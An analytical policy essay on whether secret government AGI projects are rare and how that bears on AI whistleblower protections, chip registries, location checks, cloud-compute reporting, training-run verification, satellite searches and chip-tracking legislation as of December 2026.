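If hidden projects are rare, a hotline for reporting them will receive mostly false alarms. Suppose that one country in a hundred has a secret project, that a real project has a 26% chance of producing a tip in a given year, and that every country has a 5% chance of producing a convincing false one. A hundred countries would then produce about five false tips a year and one true tip roughly every four years. The office running the hotline would receive about twenty false tips for each true one, which would make it hard to keep taking tips seriously.

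The same office would still be useful for known companies, where there is more to report and reports are easier to check. If an employee says that Anthropic has suppressed a test result, a regulator knows where to send a request for documents. Anthropic could also lose investors and customers, so it has more reason to respond than a military laboratory does.

Open companies publish a lot, but they still need whistleblowers because regulators rely mostly on the companies' own summaries. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to mislead people about catastrophic risks, and any employee may report a violation, which makes the disclosure rules harder to ignore.

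Employees can report only what they notice and understand, so better whistleblower protection would not have helped much at OpenAI in May 2026 unless someone had understood the early signs of trouble. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample began by reporting internally, so a company that takes early reports seriously can catch some problems before anyone needs to go to a regulator.

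The law also already gives whistleblowers the most protection at known companies. California excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the European directive excludes some national security matters. The proposed federal law would protect only lawful disclosures, so it would not cover giving classified documents to a newspaper. An older US law protects many government employees who report a substantial and specific danger, but it excludes employees of the main intelligence agencies. If a government hid an AGI project inside one of those agencies, the person best placed to expose it might therefore have almost no legal protection.

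That makes whistleblowing worth supporting even for someone who thinks hidden projects are very unlikely, but it isn't a good reason to feel safe from them. A whistleblowing channel built for OpenAI's employees might still expose a secret project if the project tried to recruit one of them.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies can reasonably worry that whistleblowers will give away valuable research or help a hostile government steal a model. The San Francisco Public Press reports that some AI safety groups, including some that AI firms fund, have also warned that requiring too much transparency could make the leading companies less competitive.

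A confidential report to a regulator carries much less risk than publication. SB 53 and the federal bill don't explicitly protect employees who go to the press. The EU sometimes does, but allows people to reveal trade secrets only when doing so is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. A whistleblower can usually leave out information that would help competitors. For example, an employee can report that the company skipped a safety test without revealing how to train the model.

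According to Koivula and Koch, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, runs a service for employees who want advice before they report anything. It lets them ask experts questions anonymously and without disclosing confidential information.

Whistleblowing can also protect secrets. The federal bill covers reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. For example, an employee who finds that a contractor's password gives access to an unreleased model should be able to warn the authorities without fear of losing their job.

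The objection is stronger when the report goes to an international body. An American who tells a treaty inspectorate about a secret American project may also be telling Chinese officials where it is and how advanced it is. The inspectorate could limit who sees the details and ask only for what it needs to find the site, but the rival government would still learn that the project exists, which is what a whistleblower is supposed to reveal under a treaty that bans such projects.

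## Which monitoring and compute-tracking proposals matter if hidden projects are rare

Searching for secret AI laboratories is worth less if few exist, but how much less depends on what else the search tools can do. A chip registry, for example, might help locate a hidden cluster, and it could also show that a well-known company has more chips than it reported.

A tool's value is the harm it prevents in hidden projects plus the harm it prevents in open ones. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm, whoever caused it. Let p be the chance that a hidden project causes one if nobody intervenes, and suppose there is a 20% chance that a known company causes one by breaking the rules. Tool A, perhaps a satellite search, stops half of the hidden cases and none of the open ones. Tool B, perhaps a chip registry, stops a fifth of each.

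Value of A = 0.5 × 100 × p = 50p

Value of B = (0.2 × 100 × p) + (0.2 × 100 × 0.2) = 20p + 4

The two tools are equally valuable when p is about 13%. If p is 5%, A prevents 2.5 units of harm and B prevents 5. If p is 30%, A prevents 15 and B prevents 10.

These numbers are all invented, and nobody has a good estimate of p. The forecasting workshop on government-led AI put the chance of an American project under military or intelligence control at about 16%. Some of those projects would be public and many would do no harm, which suggests that p is below 13% for the United States. But other countries could have hidden projects too.

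The comparison also matters less if a government can afford both tools. If B is already in place and the tools catch cases independently of each other, 80p units of hidden harm remain, and adding A prevents half of that. At a p of 5%, A is then worth 2 units instead of 2.5. So if hidden projects are rare, the satellite search may be a lower priority than B without being a waste of money.

### Known chips, new chips and missing chips

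Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute threshold into three sub-problems. Inspectors have to make sure chips in monitored buildings obey the rules (which Koopmanschap and Barten call preventing escape from the control regime), make sure new chips go into monitored buildings (preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition), and find existing unmonitored chips (detecting hidden capacity).

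Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals under these headings. Their tables list 34 kinds of measure, of which 15 deal with chips already under control, 11 with new chips and 8 with hidden ones. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and two include no measures for finding hidden sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard the emphasis on known chips as a gap, because inspectors who can't find hidden sites monitor only the chips that people choose to show them. If hidden projects are rare, though, that emphasis looks about right. In that case, the openness argument counts against less than a quarter of the measures on the list. Even Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, since progress there may be harder.

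Solving one of these problems can make another easier. If every new chip went into a monitored building, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. This is a good reason to start tracking chips early, and it supports Harack's case for working on verification before there is a treaty. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been doubling about every nine months. If the world's total kept growing at that rate, it would be 16 times larger in three years, and today's compute would be about 6% of it. A registry that started now and recorded every new chip would therefore cover about 94% of the world's AI compute by then, even if it included no existing chips. If governments waited three years for a treaty, they would have to trace all of it.

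### Registries and location checks

A chip registry works much like a vehicle registry. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and records the buyer. Owners report when they transfer a chip or move it to another building. Inspectors visit a sample of sites and compare the chips they find with the records.

A location check can do some of this remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond can't have come from more than 100 kilometres away. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone copies the key to another machine.

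If prosecutors are right about the replica servers in the Megaspeed case, those servers would have failed this test, because a replica has no genuine chip to sign the reply.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown's CSET reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it can't show which building a chip is in or what it is being used for. A chip in a secret data centre would presumably be offline and wouldn't respond. The registry would then show that the chip was missing but not where it had gone. If 20,000 chips from the same buyer stopped responding in the same month, an intelligence agency would at least know whom to investigate.

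### What cloud companies could report

Registries identify who owns a chip, which may not help much when the owner rents it out. Under a reporting rule, a cloud company would check who each large customer is and who ultimately controls that customer. The company would then add up the computing power the customer uses across all the company's sites, and tell the government or apply for a licence when the total passed a threshold.

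The United States has had a rule of this kind since 19 November 2026, though its purpose is to limit China's access to chips. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule should stop companies from evading limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

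"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. These would draw less than a megawatt, so a satellite search would probably miss them, but a cloud company renting them out would see them in its billing records.

A customer could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several sites. The rule counts linked data centres as one, which partly prevents this, but a customer could still use several unconnected providers or hide behind a shell company. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

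The rule would do nothing about an American company that rented a million chips in Texas for a secret project. A domestic reporting rule could address that case, and it would also be useful for monitoring known companies. A regulator could learn that a developer had started a training run ten times larger than its last one months before the developer announced a model.

### Checking the work inside a known data centre

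When a developer declares how it used its compute, Baker and colleagues want inspectors to confirm that it produced its models as described and that the models pass any required tests. Inspectors also need to confirm that the reported jobs account for everything the chips did. Otherwise, a developer could honestly report a permitted job and run a forbidden one alongside it.

One way to check a declared training run is to repeat small parts of it:

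1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records the code, data and random settings it used.
2. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, so that it can't alter the copy later without their noticing.
3. After the run, the inspectors pick some of the intervals between copies at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the training and checks that it arrives at the next.

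Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 50 of them. If inspectors rerun 60 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false one, using 6% of the original run's computing power.

In practice, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance when they compare outputs, and a cheat can exploit it. Baker and colleagues also list detecting data and code designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem.

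Inspectors can look for unreported jobs by comparing the declared work with the electricity the chips used. For example, a site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose the developer declares jobs that used 60 million, but the power readings suggest that the chips were busy for 70 million. At the speed in Parshall's calculations, the chips could have done nearly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the missing 10 million chip-hours, which is well above the European Union's threshold for its strictest rules. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed jobs that nobody logged, but inspectors would know to ask about the gap.

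Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: power readings, security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Each layer should be able to detect violations by itself. If three layers each missed half of all violations and failed independently, together they would miss one in eight. But a government that can evade one layer may also be good at evading the others, so the real share missed would probably be higher.

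The technical layers aren't ready. In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably evade them until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so they could start sooner.

Known developers are the obvious choice for testing the technical layers. Baker and colleagues suggest running voluntary pilot programmes with companies and having outside experts try to break the equipment. OpenAI or Anthropic could let a trusted group attach sensors to one cluster next year. Secret laboratories can't volunteer, so inspectors will probably have to practise on open projects to develop methods that work on hidden ones once they are found.

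### Searching for everything else

Analysts can use either satellite images or electricity records to list suspicious buildings. They then cross off known data centres, factories and other businesses that use a lot of electricity, and look for more evidence about the rest. Aircraft can photograph the same buildings in much finer detail, but a country can refuse them entry to its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites are the only one of the three methods that a government can use on a rival without the rival's cooperation.

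The usefulness of a satellite search depends on the compute limit it enforces. The four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's sample that limit the size of training runs set that limit between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. On Parshall's assumptions, a two-year run at the upper limit would take about 20,000 H100s, and a satellite would usually find an undisguised site of that size. A two-year run at the lower limit would take about 20 H100s, which no satellite would find, so under the strictest limit a search could catch only the largest violations.

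In a challenge inspection, one government names a suspected site, and inspectors arrive before the owner has time to move the chips. If they find AI hardware, they compare it with the registry and ask for records of its use. Six of the eight proposals include such inspections, which could expose a hidden site or catch a known company using a declared site for an undeclared purpose. But without a treaty, foreign inspectors have no right to enter.

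| Proposal | When it is most useful | Who has to cooperate | What it could do about the other kind of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Now, with open developers and chip buyers | Chip makers and owners | Show which chips have gone missing |
| Reporting by cloud companies | Now, with open developers | Cloud companies | Expose a secret project that rents its chips |
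| Sensors and voluntary test programmes in data centres | Now, with open developers | The developer | Develop methods for later inspections |
| Mandatory reruns of declared training | Only under a treaty | The developer and its government | Very little until someone finds the site |
| Full accounting of each data centre's power use | Only under a treaty | The owner and its government | Catch a hidden project inside a declared site |
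| Challenge inspections | Only under a treaty | The host government | Check a suspected hidden site |
| Satellite search for unknown buildings | Only against hidden sites | Nobody | Very little |
| Search of electricity records | Only against hidden sites | Utilities | Very little |

A few of these proposals could still matter if hidden projects are rare. A country that passed its own law limiting training runs could require reruns without waiting for a treaty. Satellites are also useful for watching known sites, as Epoch AI does to estimate how quickly a company is expanding. Only the search for unknown buildings loses most of its value if there are no hidden projects.

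### Chip-tracking law in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is the main American proposal for tracking chips after export. It would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad that shows whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose location signals, inspections of the buyer's site or statements from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement is much weaker evidence than a signal from the chip.

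The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections. If owners can predict when inspectors will arrive, they can move the evidence first. This seems right, and Congress could fix the problem by adding the words "without notice".

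The bill applies to chips that leave the United States or move within a foreign country. It therefore wouldn't create a registry of the chips in OpenAI's or Anthropic's American data centres, or reveal a secret American project that got its chips within the United States.

By 4 December the bill was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet released the final text. Also on 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate for the measures who put the chance that at least a couple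 would pass at up to 65%.

*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) covers a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the scandal had made the chip bills more likely to pass. Because the scandal is about China, any law it helps to pass will probably remain focused on China.

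The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign customers who use chips over the internet. It had not become law by early December, but the Commerce Department's November rule already does part of what the act would do. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills bound for the defence package, also deals with Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the new rule into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to withdraw.

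On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from data about the server and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

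Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The tracking works on a useful scale, but it covers only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, which includes other manufacturers' chips.

The industry's main objection to the Chip Security Act now looks weak. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put that in writing, but less than three weeks later Nvidia announced a tracking requirement of its own.

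### Are hidden projects rare because someone is watching?

If governments avoid secret projects because they expect to get caught, p is low partly because of detection tools. Cutting those tools because p is low could then make secret projects more common.

Suppose that p would be 20% without any satellite search, and that the search deters three-quarters of the projects, leaving p at 5%. The search then cuts expected harm from 20 units to 2.5, preventing 17.5 units. An official who applies the formula for Tool A to the remaining 5% will conclude that the search prevents only 2.5 units, one-seventh of the true figure. The official might then replace the search with Tool B, which looks better at 5%, and find that hidden projects had become four times as likely.

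A monitoring tool doesn't have to be very reliable to deter a secret project. If success would be worth 100 to a government and discovery would mean a loss of 150 from sanctions or sabotage, the government should give up the idea once it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40%. If the loss were only 25, it would carry on until the chance reached 80%. A believable threat of punishment may therefore achieve more than better satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detection but don't say what response would be enough to deter a violation.

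This objection would be serious under a treaty, but it doesn't explain much about the present. No inspectors are looking for secret AGI projects, and an American company that built one today wouldn't be breaking any ban. The cost of frontier AI and the shortage of people who can build it better explain why such projects seem rare. Governments may still fear each other's spies and saboteurs, but that is a reason to hide a project as well as a reason not to start one.

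### When a rare disaster outweighs everything else

The value comparison assumed that a hidden project would do the same harm as an open one. If a hidden project could do ten times as much harm, A would be worth 500p and B would be worth 200p + 4. A would then be better if p were above 1.3%, and few people could confidently rule out a chance that small.

A hidden project might well be more dangerous than an open one, because its leaders might want AI mainly as a weapon and nobody outside could warn the public. But while AGI development is legal, the leading companies would probably reach any dangerous capability first, so the worst disaster seems at least as likely to come from one of them as from a hidden project. This would no longer hold if a ban had stopped those companies.

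The potential harm isn't enough to justify a tool, however, because the tool also has to work. If A stops a share *a* of hidden cases, and a hidden disaster is *k* times as bad as an open one, A is the better tool when p is above this value:

Break-even p = 4 ÷ (100 × k × (a − 0.2))

| Harm from a hidden project compared with an open one | If A stops 30% of hidden cases | If A stops 50% | If A stops 80% |
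|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 80% | 27% | 13% |
| The same | 40% | 13% | 7% |
| Ten times as much | 4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

If A stops 20% of hidden projects or fewer, B is the better choice however bad the disaster would be, because B stops at least as many hidden projects and also helps with open ones. A satellite search could easily be that ineffective against small or disguised sites.

The possibility of a rare catastrophe is a good reason to care about hidden projects, but it doesn't favour tools designed specifically to find them. A registry that stops a fifth of secret projects by depriving them of chips could reduce the risk more than a search that seems better suited to the task.

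Intelligence agencies already own the satellites needed to search for data centres. Assigning a few more analysts to the search might cost so little that it would be justified even if the probability of a hidden project were very small. Sending inspectors to thousands of sites with suspicious cooling equipment would be much harder to justify.

### Privacy, trade and sovereignty

Tools that monitor everyone also burden the great majority who have nothing to hide. If B's burden were equivalent to 2 units of harm and A's to half a unit, A would become the better choice at a p of about 8% instead of 13%. This counts against registries and workload checks more than satellites, which require no paperwork from the people they monitor.

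Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. A location check reveals little more than the region a chip is in. Repeating part of a training run is far more intrusive, because the model, data and code must be put on the inspectors' computer, and these are what a rival would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues want equipment that keeps them secret. They would also limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exclude nearly all universities and small companies.

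The November rule already burdens trade by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking software if it helped customers get their chips.

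His answer suggests that tracking can sometimes make trade easier. A government may block sales to a whole country when it can't tell where the chips go, and tracking gives it less reason to do so. Baker and colleagues make the same argument about chip use. Reliable checks on how buyers use their chips could replace some of today's broad export bans.

Sovereignty is harder to deal with. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's sample include a kill switch for disabling chips remotely. No government would want its hospitals or army to depend on chips that a rival could turn off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, which would help if the parties included the government that owned the chips. A location check alone is much easier to accept, and separating it from the kill switch would probably make a registry more popular.

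China has already objected to the American bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the complaint in July, when lawmakers were moving to put the measures in the defence bill. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may defeat a verification scheme before any technical limit does. A registry meant to support a treaty would need China to declare its chips and trust the people keeping the records. Building the first version for use against Chinese chip buyers is a bad way to earn that trust, even if the technology is the same.
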